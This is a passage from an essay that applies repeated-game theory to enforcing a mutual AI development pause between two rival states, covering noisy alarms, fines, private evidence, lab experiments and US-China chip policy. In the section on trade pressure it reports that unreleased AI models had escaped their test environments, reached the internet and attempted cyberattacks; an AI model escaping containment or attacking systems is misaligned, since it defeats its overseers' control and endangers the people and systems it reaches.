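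Suppose each kind of evidence produces an alarm in 5% of years if B complies and 30% if it cheats. Over a year, they are equally useful. But the results are very different if A and B review the evidence more often and respond to each review separately, and B can change its conduct between reviews. In the table, leaks and clearances arrive at random and at a steady rate, and both sides are patient enough to reach the best payoff.

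| Time between reviews | L with bad news | Best payoff with bad news | L with good news | Best payoff with good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.0 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Six months | 6.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| Three months | 6.7 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 0 |
| One month | 6.9 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0 |

With bad news, shorter intervals make a leak less likely whether B complies or cheats, but a leak remains much more likely if B cheats. Shorter intervals work less well with good news, because even an honest B will often have no clearance. In a three-month interval, an honest B would lack one 47% of the time and a cheating B 74% of the time. If A and B started a race whenever B went three months without a clearance, they would race so often that the agreement would be worthless.

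The bad-news column improves slightly because the yearly review in this example records only whether there was a leak, not how many. If it counted the leaks, A and B could start racing only after a year with at least two. The best payoff would then be about 0.97, but only if the yearly discount factor were at least 0.95.

Fudenberg and Levine also considered evidence that is the sum of many small readings, as electricity use might be. If cheating raises only the average reading, cooperation collapses as the interval between reviews shrinks towards zero, however patient the monitored player is, because random variation over a short interval hides the change in the average. Punishing only readings above a very high threshold would make false alarms rare, but cheating would push readings past it too seldom for punishment to be worthwhile. If cheating also makes the readings more erratic, extreme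 readings are strong evidence of cheating, and a patient player can get close to the full value of cooperation.

These results favour rare, conclusive inspections over frequent, weak ones, at least if each inspection has its own consequences. Suppose a monthly check raises an alarm 20% of the time if B complies and 30% if it cheats. The ratio of these rates is only 1.5, so a plan that responds to each check separately can't support any restraint. But a yearly inspection that sometimes found proof of cheating and never accused an honest B could support an unbroken pause between patient rivals, as in the earlier example of a photographed facility.

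Weak checks become more useful when A and B pool the results. If they waited a year and punished B only after at least six alarms in twelve checks, they would punish it in about 2% of years if it complied and 12% if it cheated all year. The ratio is again about six and the best payoff about 0.8. However, the yearly discount factor would have to be at least 0.93, and the calculation assumes that B chooses its conduct for a whole year at a time. A and B could therefore collect evidence continuously but decide only occasionally whether to punish, provided that B couldn't gain a decisive lead before the next decision.

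### How people respond to noise

In laboratory games, people don't usually follow the strict plans that theory suggests. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, at a rate of one in eight in the main versions. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they saw only their partner's resulting move, not the choice the partner had intended.

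Cooperating cost a player two points and gave the partner three, four, five or eight points. With a benefit of four, the payoffs were double those in the table for A and B. When the benefit was three, no cooperative equilibrium existed, and players cooperated in 32% of their choices by the end of the session. They cooperated in 49% when the benefit was four and in about 60% when it was five or eight.

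Many players allowed for the possibility that a partner's first defection was an error. When the benefit was four or more, they kept cooperating after it 63–67% of the time. When the benefit was eight and the computer made no errors, they did so only 42% of the time. Players were less willing to return to cooperation once they had started punishing, doing so in 18% of the relevant rounds when the benefit was four and in about a third when it was five or eight.

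Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and then simulated how well each would do against that mix of opponents. The table shows the expected points for some of these strategies.

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 21.04 |
| Defect for ever after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 23.99 |
| Defect for ever after two consecutive rounds with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 27.90 |
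| Copy the partner's last move | 2.40 | 8.71 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row by the partner | 1.53 | 8.69 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 28.13 |

When cooperation was very valuable, punishing only after two defections in a row earned 24% more than punishing forever after a single defection. Most of that advantage came from being willing to cooperate again. Copying the partner's last move, which punishes the first defection but forgives quickly, earned only about 2% less than waiting for two defections.

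With payoffs that match those of A and B, patience with a first offence helped less, and forgiveness helped only players who punished at the first defection. The most successful strategy people used, which was to tolerate one bad round but defect forever after two in a row, earned only 6% more than always defecting.

These figures depend on how the other players behaved. If everyone waited for two defections in a row before punishing, a player could do better by alternating between defection and cooperation, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to be this lenient. If A announced that it would always overlook a first alarm, B could exploit that promise. Hardly anyone in the experiment seems to have exploited lenient partners this way, but a government with more at stake might.

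Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, retested one main finding from each of 18 papers and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original for 11. FORRT's replication atlas lists *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* among the successes. Because only one of its findings was retested, most of its detailed results about strategies still rest on the original experiment.

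Evans and Sesmero found in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* that people cooperated less when their payoffs were noisy, apparently because they drew wrong conclusions about what others had done. But in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, where players knew how often the signals were wrong, they cooperated at least as much with noisy signals as with perfect monitoring. A and B may likewise do better if they agree in advance on what counts as an alarm and how often to expect false ones.

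No published experiment appears to have applied random errors to only one player's actions. In the study by Fudenberg and colleagues, every player could be blamed for a defection they hadn't intended, which may have made them readier to excuse a partner's defection. A has no such reason for leniency, because B can always see what A has done.

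## Penalties that fall on the suspect alone

When an alarm about B sends both sides back to racing, A loses as much as B does, although nobody suspects A. A penalty that transferred payoff from B to A would deter B without this waste. Such a penalty requires evidence that shows whose conduct caused the alarm, a property game theorists call identifiability.

### A failure that either partner could have caused

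*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two business partners whose evidence lacks this property. Each chooses how much effort to put into a project without seeing the other's choice. The chance of success is the sum of the two efforts, up to 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and in one of the paper's cases an effort of *a* costs the partner who makes it 2.8*a*². The table shows what the partners can achieve.

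| | Effort of each | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single play | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best repeated plan | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Efficient effort | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

When the game is played once, each partner does too little because half the benefit of extra effort goes to the other. Both would do best with an effort of 0.36 each, but the project would still fail 29% of the time, and the partners couldn't tell from a failure whether anyone had slacked, or who. To deter slacking, they would have to punish both partners after failures even when neither had slacked, which would do them too much harm.

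In the best repeated plan, the partners overwork instead. With efforts of 0.5, success is certain, so a failure would prove that someone slacked, and both would then return permanently to the low effort of a single play. They never have to carry out this threat, but overworking loses them nearly two-thirds of what they could have gained by cooperating. The ceiling of 0.30 is the same at every discount factor below 1, so patience doesn't help.

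Radner and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the need for rewards. A partner whose effort is hidden must receive more than its average payoff after a good result and less after a bad one. If both partners' efforts are hidden and only their joint result is visible, both must receive more than their average at the same time, which requires those averages to be well below the best feasible payoffs. If only one partner's effort is hidden, the other can pay the reward and collect the penalty. Radner had already shown that patient players can come as close to efficiency as they like in such one-sided relationships, such as that between an employer and a worker.

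### Telling one player's breach from the other's

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to games with noisy public signals. Its central condition is that there are plans from which a deviation by one player never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

A player can also deviate at random, advancing in some periods and pausing in others. Suppose A and B shared one alarm that sounded in 5% of periods if both paused, 20% if A alone advanced and 30% if B alone advanced. B could imitate A's breach by advancing in a random 60% of periods, which would also raise the alarm rate to 20%. The alarm rate therefore can't show which player deviated.

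In a later correction, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *Erratum*, the condition appears as an equation about matrices. Each player has a matrix with one row for every action it could take and one column for every signal. The entries are the probabilities of the signals when the other player keeps to the plan. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows that remain after removing any that a combination of the others could reproduce. For A and B, the condition is

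rank(both matrices stacked) = rank(A's matrix) + rank(B's matrix) − 1.

The 1 is subtracted because both matrices include the row for mutual compliance. If everyone can see A's conduct and the alarm concerns only B, the rows are as follows.

| | A pauses, no alarm | A pauses, alarm | A advances, no alarm | A advances, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B advances | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
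| Only A advances | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A's matrix has rows for "both pause" and "only A advances", and B's has rows for "both pause" and "only B advances". Each matrix has rank 2, and the stack of the two has rank 3, as the equation requires. A single shared alarm has only two possible readings, so its stack would have rank 2 at most.

If the equation holds for every combination of definite actions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave both better off than in the one-shot game. According to a summary of the theorem, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), harsher punishments also require individual full rank, meaning that no row in a player's own matrix is a combination of its other rows. A and B's signals also meet this condition, though neither side can push the other below its race payoff anyway.

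According to the same summary, the partners in the earlier example lose so much because they have many possible levels of effort but only two possible results, and Green and Porter's price wars waste profit only because the plan treats all the firms alike. Even slightly unequal treatment of the firms would make the theorem hold again.

### A fine of 4

Suppose that B pays A 4 after every alarm, and that A pays B 0.2 at the start of every period. B's average payoff in each period is then

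The suspect's payoff is 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1 if it pauses and 2 + 0.2 − 0.30 × 4 = 1 if it advances in secret.

B gains nothing by cheating, and a slightly larger fine would make cheating a loss. A pays 0.2 and gets the same amount back on average, so it also averages 1. False alarms are as common as before, but they no longer interrupt the pause or reduce the total payoff. When both sides raced after an alarm, each averaged at most 0.8. The arrangement also protects A, because even if B always cheated, A would average −1 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 0, the same as in a race.

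No court would make B pay. Goldluecke and Kranz (2010), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, showed that a player will pay at most d/(1 − d) times the difference between its average payoffs under the agreement and after refusing to pay. If refusal means an endless race, that difference is 1 for B, so B will pay the penalty of 4 only if d is at least 0.8. At the yearly discount factor, d = 0.86, B would pay up to 6. A, whose own cheating is visible, keeps the agreement if d is at least 0.5.

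In general, the fine must equal the gain from cheating divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The regular fee equals the fine times the false-alarm rate. This arrangement gives each side an average payoff of 1, and the table compares it with the best they can do by punishing both.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Fine | Fee per period | Lowest d with a fine | Best average payoff if both are punished |
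|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 27% | 4 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The evidence in the top row is useless for mutual punishment, but it sustains an unbroken pause when B is fined for alarms. The earlier 87% ceiling on restraint doesn't apply, because it came from the need for B's payoff to vary, and the fines vary it while both sides keep pausing.

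Refusal needn't end the agreement for good. Goldluecke and Kranz found that players who can make payments, or destroy money, can reach every equilibrium payoff with plans in which a refusal brings one period of punishment and then a payment to restore the original terms. At a yearly discount factor of 0.86, B would face a year of racing and then have to pay 6. A would have good reason to go through with this because it would come out ahead. Goldluecke and Kranz note that the lysine and citric acid cartels made similar transfers through sales between their members.

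### Paying with permission to advance

If money can't change hands, B could keep pausing while A advances alone. In the payoff table, each such period lowers B's payoff by 2 and raises A's by 1, compared with both pausing, so two of them reduce B's payoff as much as the fine would. With one alarm in twenty periods, A would advance alone about a tenth of the time. If both were very patient, B would average about 0.8 and A about 1.1. This is no better for B than having both sides race after an alarm, but A's average is 0.3 higher.

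They could waste less by keeping a running balance instead of settling after each alarm. B's balance would rise by 0.2 for every quiet period and fall by 3.8 for every alarm, so the entries would cancel out over twenty periods with one false alarm. One side could advance alone only when the balance, with interest, passed an agreed limit. More patient players can set wider limits and have to advance less often. This is roughly how patient players can approach full efficiency without money.

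This penalty would be awkward to use in a pause in AI development. While A advanced alone, it might build the very systems that the pause was meant to prevent, and it might gain a lead that no later credit could cancel. B would also have to keep pausing during that time, and A would still have only the same weak alarm to tell whether B was complying.

### Cheating that leaves the alarm rate unchanged

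Suppose that B could also work at a hidden site, where it would gain only 0.5 but the alarm would sound in 5% of periods, just as it would if B paused. B would then expect to pay the same in fines whether or not it used the site, even if each fine were 400 instead of 4. The site therefore makes a complete pause unenforceable, however well the alarm detects other cheating.

Cheng's *Folk Theorem with One-sided Information* (2000) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a folk theorem in games where only one player's conduct is hidden. The payoffs that players can sustain come from combinations of non-randomized actions in which no player has a deviation that is both profitable and undetectable. A wouldn't need to detect the hidden site, for example, if running it left B worse off.

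A and B might therefore limit their agreement to activities that leave evidence. If small projects leave no trace but large ones do, they might permit small projects and ban large ones. A would gain less from this partial pause than from a complete one, but B could not profit by breaking it without being detected.

Cheng also argues for a different lower bound on the payoff a player can be made to accept, the "enforceable maximum payoff". The usual bound can assume punishments that the hidden player would have a secret reason not to carry out. This isn't a problem when the punishment is a race, because advancing is already each side's best reply.

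### Gradual and sudden evidence

Whether A and B need transfers also depends on how the evidence arrives. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) studies two players who can change their conduct at short intervals. Some of their information arrives gradually, like a price that constantly moves a little, and the rest arrives in sudden events, such as an accident or the loss of a large customer. When the intervals are short enough, sudden events can support both transfers and value burning, while gradual information can support only transfers.

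Random variation hides the effect of cheating over a short interval, as with the electricity readings discussed earlier. If A and B make each period a hundred times shorter and their information arrives gradually, a threat that still deters cheating leads to about ten times as many false punishments a year. Transfers still work because A receives whatever B loses when a reading is false.

When evidence arrives gradually, the best payments are close to proportional to the reading. Suppose an agreed meter tracked the electricity use of B's data centres. B would pay A for each unit above the level expected of a complying country and receive money for each unit below it. B would break even over time if it complied, but would pay more on average if it ran banned projects. A leaked document about banned work, by contrast, could trigger either a fine or a temporary return to racing.

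The result assumes that cheating changes the average reading but not how much the readings vary. It also applies to frequent decisions, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that players who act less often can sometimes do much better. Transfers still require readings that distinguish one player's cheating from the other's. In earlier work on firms that sell identical goods, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that collusion fails even when the plan can treat the firms differently, because the market price doesn't show which firm overproduced.

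### What one state could pay another

The calculation treats the fine as cash that is worth as much to A as it costs B. It also assumes that B will pay for an alarm that both sides believe is false. A treaty could make paying easier by calling the payment an automatic adjustment after a certain reading, with no finding of guilt. B would already have received the regular fee, which compensates it for false alarms. Even so, a government that denied cheating would have trouble explaining the payment at home. A deposit with a third country would make the first payment certain, but B would have to refill it after each alarm, so the condition on B's patience would still apply. The fine also gives A a motive to invent alarms if only A sees the evidence.

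Most proposals for putting pressure on a rival involve trade. A ban on trade is a poor substitute for a fine because the country that imposes it loses too. McFaul warned in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) that a sharp or complete decoupling from China would cost the US economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Chip firms are particularly exposed. According to Lawfare, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. A tariff is closer to a fine because it raises revenue for the government, though the country's own importers may bear part of the cost.

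If A is the United States and B is China, the regular fee could be advanced chips, which the United States would withhold after an alarm. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, so that the US advantage stays fixed. The United States could use the same method to raise or lower exports according to the evidence.

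It is less clear how much China would value the chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) maintained that China didn't want the chips Washington had just agreed to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported signs that Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. Yet AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The companies evidently want the chips, but the government, which would decide whether to keep a pause, wants to avoid depending on them. Another drawback of offering chips is that they would help B advance if it cheated.

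### Trade pressure for a pacing deal

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using restrictions to obtain an agreement in the first place. They wrote in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Unreleased models had recently escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

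The threat of restrictions could make B more willing to pay a fine. If second place made the pause worth only 0.5 to B instead of 1, B would pay a fine of 4 only at a discount factor of about 0.89 or more. If staying outside the agreement also brought restrictions that reduced B's payoff by 0.5 in every period, being inside would again be worth 1 more per period than being outside, and a discount factor of 0.8 would be enough. Restrictions may therefore work better as the penalty for refusing to pay than as the fine itself, since they would reduce A's payoff only if B refused. The threat works only if A lifts the restrictions when B joins and restores them when B refuses.

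Recent US policy gives B reasons to doubt that. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting a trade truce. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that the administration's 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. In both cases A had a penalty available but also had reasons not to use it. Neither case involved an agreement that specified a penalty in advance. Such an agreement would make a failure to respond more conspicuous.

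Washington may also use the same leverage for other goals. When it approved the chip sales in late 2025, it appeared to get nothing in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described competing pressures on US controls, between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either. If China might get the chip controls relaxed by offering trade concessions, it has less reason to accept limits on AI for the same purpose.

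McFaul favours selective decoupling, a threat that would cost the United States less to carry out than a general break in trade but would also put less pressure on China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the fear that a US slowdown would let China win the AI race rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could begin to slow down with less risk while it negotiated, and would have less need to threaten restrictions that would also hurt its own firms.

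## Evidence that only the observer sees

A's best evidence about B may come from satellites, intercepted messages or informants, and A may keep it secret to protect the source. B then doesn't know when A has seen signs of a violation, so the two sides can't switch from pausing to racing at the same time.

Suppose A is certain that B is pausing and so takes any alarm to be false. A would still act on a public alarm, because it would expect B to start racing. But if only A sees the alarm, B will pause again. A's beliefs about B haven't changed, so if pausing was A's best choice before the alarm, it still is. Advancing would also look to B like an unprovoked breach. A therefore does nothing, and B, who can work this out, has no reason to comply.

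The argument fails only if A is exactly indifferent between pausing and advancing, because A could then base its choice on the alarm. Several of the solutions below depend on this exception.

### Two fruit traders

Bhaskar and van Damme study the problem in a game where two traders exchange fruit twice, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Each time, a trader can send good fruit, send bad fruit or stay out of the trade. Good fruit costs more to supply and sometimes spoils on the way, and each trader sees only the fruit that arrives. The table gives a trader's payoffs in an example where nothing spoils.

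| | Partner sends good fruit | Partner sends bad fruit | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send good fruit** | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| **Send bad fruit** | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| **Stay out** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody sends good fruit in the second round, because no later trade depends on it. Two outcomes are still stable in that round: both traders send bad fruit and get 3 each, or both stay out and get 1 each. So they can agree to trade in the second round only if good fruit arrived in the first. A trader who cheats in the first round then gains 1 but loses 2 from the punishment. If both traders could see both deliveries, this plan would work, and the loss from false punishments would shrink toward zero as spoilage became rarer.

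The plan fails when each trader sees only one delivery. A trader who was certain of the partner's honesty will blame bad fruit on spoilage. The trader's own good fruit has almost certainly arrived intact, so the partner will be ready to trade again. Trading is then worth about 3, compared with 1 for staying out. Because bad fruit goes unpunished, neither trader sends good fruit. A telephone call wouldn't help. Punishing the partner requires both traders to stay out, so a trader who believes the partner was honest gains nothing by complaining.

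### Why some cheating has to occur

A threat based on private evidence can work only if the other side sometimes cheats, because otherwise the observer learns nothing from the evidence. In Bhaskar and van Damme's solution, each trader chooses at random between two plans. An honest trader sends good fruit and trades again only if good fruit arrives, while a cheat sends bad fruit and then does not trade again.

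With the payoffs above and one good shipment in twenty spoiling, each trader acts honestly about 57% of the time. A trader who receives bad fruit can then be 94% sure that the partner cheated, and will stay out of the second round because doing so is now in the trader's own interest. This makes the threat to stay out credible.

The traders do worse when only the observer sees the evidence, even if that evidence is almost perfect. As spoilage approaches zero, the chance that a trader is honest falls to one half, and each trader's total approaches 7.5. It would approach 12 if both could see the deliveries. Bhaskar and van Damme prove that no other equilibrium comes close to the efficient result unless spoilage tends to hit both shipments together. A trader who sometimes cheats must do as well by cheating as by being honest. Against an honest partner, a cheat earns 10 and then 1, a total of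 11, so honesty can't be worth nearly 12.

Punishment is easier to coordinate when both sides have the same bad luck. If hot weather spoils both shipments, a trader who receives bad fruit has reason to think the partner did too and is about to stay out. Similarly, A's evidence may not need to be public if B usually knows when something at its own sites has looked suspicious.

A public random event can remove most of the loss. If the traders agree to forgive bad fruit when the sun shines between the two rounds, and the chance of sunshine is just under one half, the expected punishment falls from 2 to just over 1. Cheating becomes almost as profitable as honesty, so the traders can be honest nearly all the time and still be willing to cheat occasionally. If spoilage is rare enough, their totals approach 12. Forgiving at random without telling the partner wouldn't work, because after bad fruit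 a trader does better to stay out unless the partner will also forgive.

### A customer and a seller

Bhaskar and van Damme also apply the idea to an endless relationship between a customer and a seller, in which only the seller's conduct is hidden.

If the customer left for good after one bad delivery, a patient seller would always supply good fruit, because losing the customer forever would outweigh the gain from cheating. The customer would then know that bad fruit was only bad luck and would keep buying. The customer therefore has reason to leave only if the seller sometimes cheats, and the seller will sometimes cheat only if cheating is exactly as profitable as honesty.

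The solution is a public lottery that sometimes cancels the past and starts the relationship again. Suppose the seller earns 1 from good fruit and 2 from bad, the same as B earns by pausing or advancing while A pauses. Cheating today gains 1. Supplying good fruit keeps the customer with a probability of 95%, which gives the seller a chance to earn 2 by cheating next time. The two choices are equally good if

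1 = 2 × 0.95 × d × (chance of no restart).

When d is 0.86, the lottery has to restart the relationship in about 39% of periods. Between restarts, the customer buys until bad fruit arrives. The seller chooses at random between good and bad fruit until it has cheated once, and then cheats until the next restart.

Bhaskar and van Damme show that as spoilage becomes rare, this arrangement can come as close as desired to constant trade in good fruit, as long as the seller's discount factor is above a fixed threshold, which approaches 0.5 in this example. Without the lottery, they could neither find an equilibrium with any cooperation nor prove that none exists.

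The result applies when the evidence is very good. Bad fruit always arrives bad, so the detection rate is 100%, and the false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero. B's alarm is much worse on both rates. Occasional cheating by a seller also leaves the customer with only one bad box of fruit, while cheating by B would mean real work on the systems that the pause was supposed to stop.

### Paying to look

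The cost of gathering evidence creates a similar problem even when the evidence is perfect. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2003), in *Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, consider players who can pay to see exactly what the others have just done. Nobody can tell whether a player has looked. If B is certain to pause, A would learn nothing by looking, so A doesn't pay. B can then advance unseen. Any cost above zero, however small, therefore makes a trigger strategy fail.

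If B could see whether A had looked, B could treat a failure to look as a breach, which would give A a reason to look. On-site inspections have this advantage over spying, because the host knows whether the inspectors came. A treaty could require A to make a set number of visits.

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa and colleagues, 2004) gives a more elaborate solution for observation that nobody else can see. While cooperating, each player deviates with a small probability, so there is something to discover. After the players have moved, a public lottery determines whether they should all look, and usually they should not. If they find a deviation, they punish the player responsible with a probability that makes the expected punishment equal to the gain from deviating.

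The players also need a reason to look when the lottery requires it. So if no punishment follows, the lottery picks one of them for a test in the next period. The right move in the test depends on what another player did in the previous period, so a player who didn't look may get it wrong. Another player judges the move from free but noisy evidence and reports the verdict through its own later move. The next stretch of cooperation is slightly better for a player who passed and slightly worse for one who failed.

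With this plan, patient players can reach almost any payoffs that leave each better off than its worst enforceable outcome, however much looking reduces a player's payoff. For example, if looking reduced A's payoff by 5 and the lottery called for it once in a hundred periods, A would lose 0.05 per period on average. The larger the loss from looking, the more patient the players must be. Each player's conduct must also have some effect on the evidence that another player receives without looking.

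It is hard to imagine governments taking such a test by pausing or advancing work on dangerous technology. But the model implies that a monitoring programme needs some chance of finding a breach and a way to show that the monitors really looked.

### Who receives the fine

If the evidence were public, B could pay A a fine of 4 after every alarm. If only A sees the alarms, A has to report them, and each report earns it 4. A would therefore gain by reporting an alarm in every period.

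If B destroys the fine or gives it to a fund that neither side values, A gains nothing from either report and has no motive to lie. However, B also pays after false alarms, and nobody receives the money. B loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per period and averages 0.8. A still averages 1, so the pair does better than if both raced after a public alarm. B will pay the fine only if its discount factor is at least about 0.83.

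Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, studies this problem for an employer who alone sees how well a worker has done. Incentives require some value to be lost after bad results, because an employer who profited from bad results would claim they had happened even when they hadn't. Fuchs gives the example of baseball clubs that fine their players but give the money to charity.

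An employer with two workers can avoid the waste by running a tournament between them. The total paid in wages and prizes is fixed, so the employer has no reason to lie about who did better. If a pause involved several opaque countries, a fine on one could similarly go to another, but with only one opaque country, there is nobody suitable to receive the fine.

### Judging several periods together

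Fuchs shows that the employer can reduce the waste by evaluating several periods at once and imposing the loss only if every result was bad, much as the neutral inspectorate did with its two-period reports. A fine after a mixed record would be counterproductive, because B could make that record less likely by cheating in a period that would otherwise have been quiet.

An honest B expects to lose 0.2 over a whole block, the same as from judging a single period, regardless of the block's length or the discount factor. The table shows what this means for blocks of different lengths. Its last column allows for the slightly larger fines needed to offset the delay before B pays them.

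| Periods judged together | Fine | Chance that an honest B pays | Average loss per period | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.25% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 0.0125% | 0.07 | 0.9994 |

Each extra period in a block makes a false fine twenty times less likely but requires a fine twenty times as large. As players become more patient, they can use longer blocks, and the average loss approaches zero. At the yearly discount factor of 0.86, they are not patient enough to use even a two-year block.

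As with the inspectorate's reports, B must not learn the results before the block ends. This is easier to ensure when the evidence is secret, because A only has to say nothing. For relationships with no end date, Fuchs shows that any contract can be replaced by an equally good one in which the worker receives constant pay and hears nothing about performance until dismissal. In a pause, A would similarly keep its suspicions to itself until it decided to end the agreement.

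### When the observer isn't quite indifferent

A destroyed fine works only if A doesn't care at all whether B pays. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2022), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, show that if an employer has even a slight private reason to prefer one report, the employer will give that report whatever the evidence, so it gives the worker no incentive. In any equilibrium where the employer can predict the worker's effort with certainty, the worker makes no effort. Fines that go to charity have the same weakness if the employer likes or dislikes the charity.

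Rivals are especially unlikely to be indifferent. A may welcome anything that costs B money, in which case A would report an alarm every time.

Bhaskar and colleagues fix the plan by having both sides report at the same time. In a pause, B would report whether it had advanced while A reported whether it had seen an alarm, and conflicting reports would make the agreement more likely to end. B must occasionally cheat and admit it, because otherwise A would always know what B would report.

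Suppose B advances in 1% of periods. The chance that B will admit to a breach is 5.7% after an alarm and 0.7% after a quiet period, so A's evidence helps A predict B's report. If the penalty for missing a breach that B admits is much larger than the penalty for reporting an alarm that B denies, A does best to report what it saw. The penalties can be small, and patient players can get close to the full value of cooperation.

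B's confessions would also show whether A was watching. Bhaskar and colleagues note a related idea from David Rahman, which uses a worker's random choices to check whether the supervisor is monitoring. The difficulty in a pause would be persuading B to confess to breaches that A might otherwise never discover.

### Strategies that don't depend on beliefs

Theorists have shown that patient players can cooperate using private evidence that they never report. In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski published a folk theorem for games in which private monitoring is almost perfect. Takuo Sugaya's 2022 theorem covers private monitoring much more generally, although Bhaskar and colleagues point out that it applies to games in which the players move simultaneously. A and B move simultaneously, but folk theorems concern players whose discount factors are close to 1, so they don't establish whether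 a pair with a discount factor of 0.86 could keep a pause.

Much of this work builds on belief-free strategies, which leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. An indifferent player can punish without believing that the other has cheated, and doesn't need to guess what the other has seen.

A simple version, which Aoyagi and colleagues describe, depends only on the latest signal. Suppose A pauses with probability *a* after a quiet period and with a lower probability *b* after an alarm. By advancing, B gains 1 today but raises the chance of an alarm by q − p. This lowers the chance that A will pause next period by (q − p)(*a* − *b*), and a pause by A is worth 2 to B whatever B does. B is therefore indifferent if

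2d(q − p)(*a* − *b*) = 1.

If A's evidence were wrong 10% of the time in either direction and d were 0.86, A could always pause after a quiet period and pause 27% of the time after an alarm. B sees A's conduct exactly, so B could always pause after A paused and pause 42% of the time after A advanced. Neither would then have a reason to depart from the plan. If both began by pausing, A would average 1 and B about 0.88.

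With the weaker alarm in the running example, q − p is only 0.25, so *a* and *b* would have to differ by about 2.3. This strategy is impossible because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A would need either an alarm whose detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by at least 0.58, or a strategy that uses a longer record.

*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) objects more generally that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium except permanent defection is unstable. If everyone in a large population follows a belief-free strategy, a few players can begin to defect whenever the strategy makes defection as good as cooperation. They do better than the others in any mixture of the two groups, so their behaviour spreads, and players who always defect can then take over.

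However, Heller cites a result by Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the structure of the evidence. Together, the two results mean that only permanent defection survives both kinds of disturbance. Heller leaves open whether another strategy could support stable cooperation when the players' errors are independent and they can't communicate. Some equilibria in which players report their evidence do pass a version of the population test, which supports giving A and B a formal way to exchange reports.

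Two governments may choose their policies more deliberately than the members of a large population do. But a belief-free plan requires A to start advancing after an alarm even though A has no positive reason to do so. It also gives A no reason to pay for evidence. Miyagawa and colleagues point out that a player gains nothing by looking if defection is always a best choice.

### How people use private evidence

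In the laboratory, people cooperate on private evidence more readily than these difficulties suggest. A 2019 experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues involved 206 people across twelve sessions, four for each kind of monitoring. Players had a new partner for each game, which lasted about ten rounds on average, and afterward saw the full history of both sides' choices and signals.

The table gives results from Aoyagi and colleagues. The first two rows cover the last four games in each session. The strategy shares are estimates. A lenient strategy is one that doesn't always punish a single bad signal.

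| | Perfect monitoring | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and then seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Players who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

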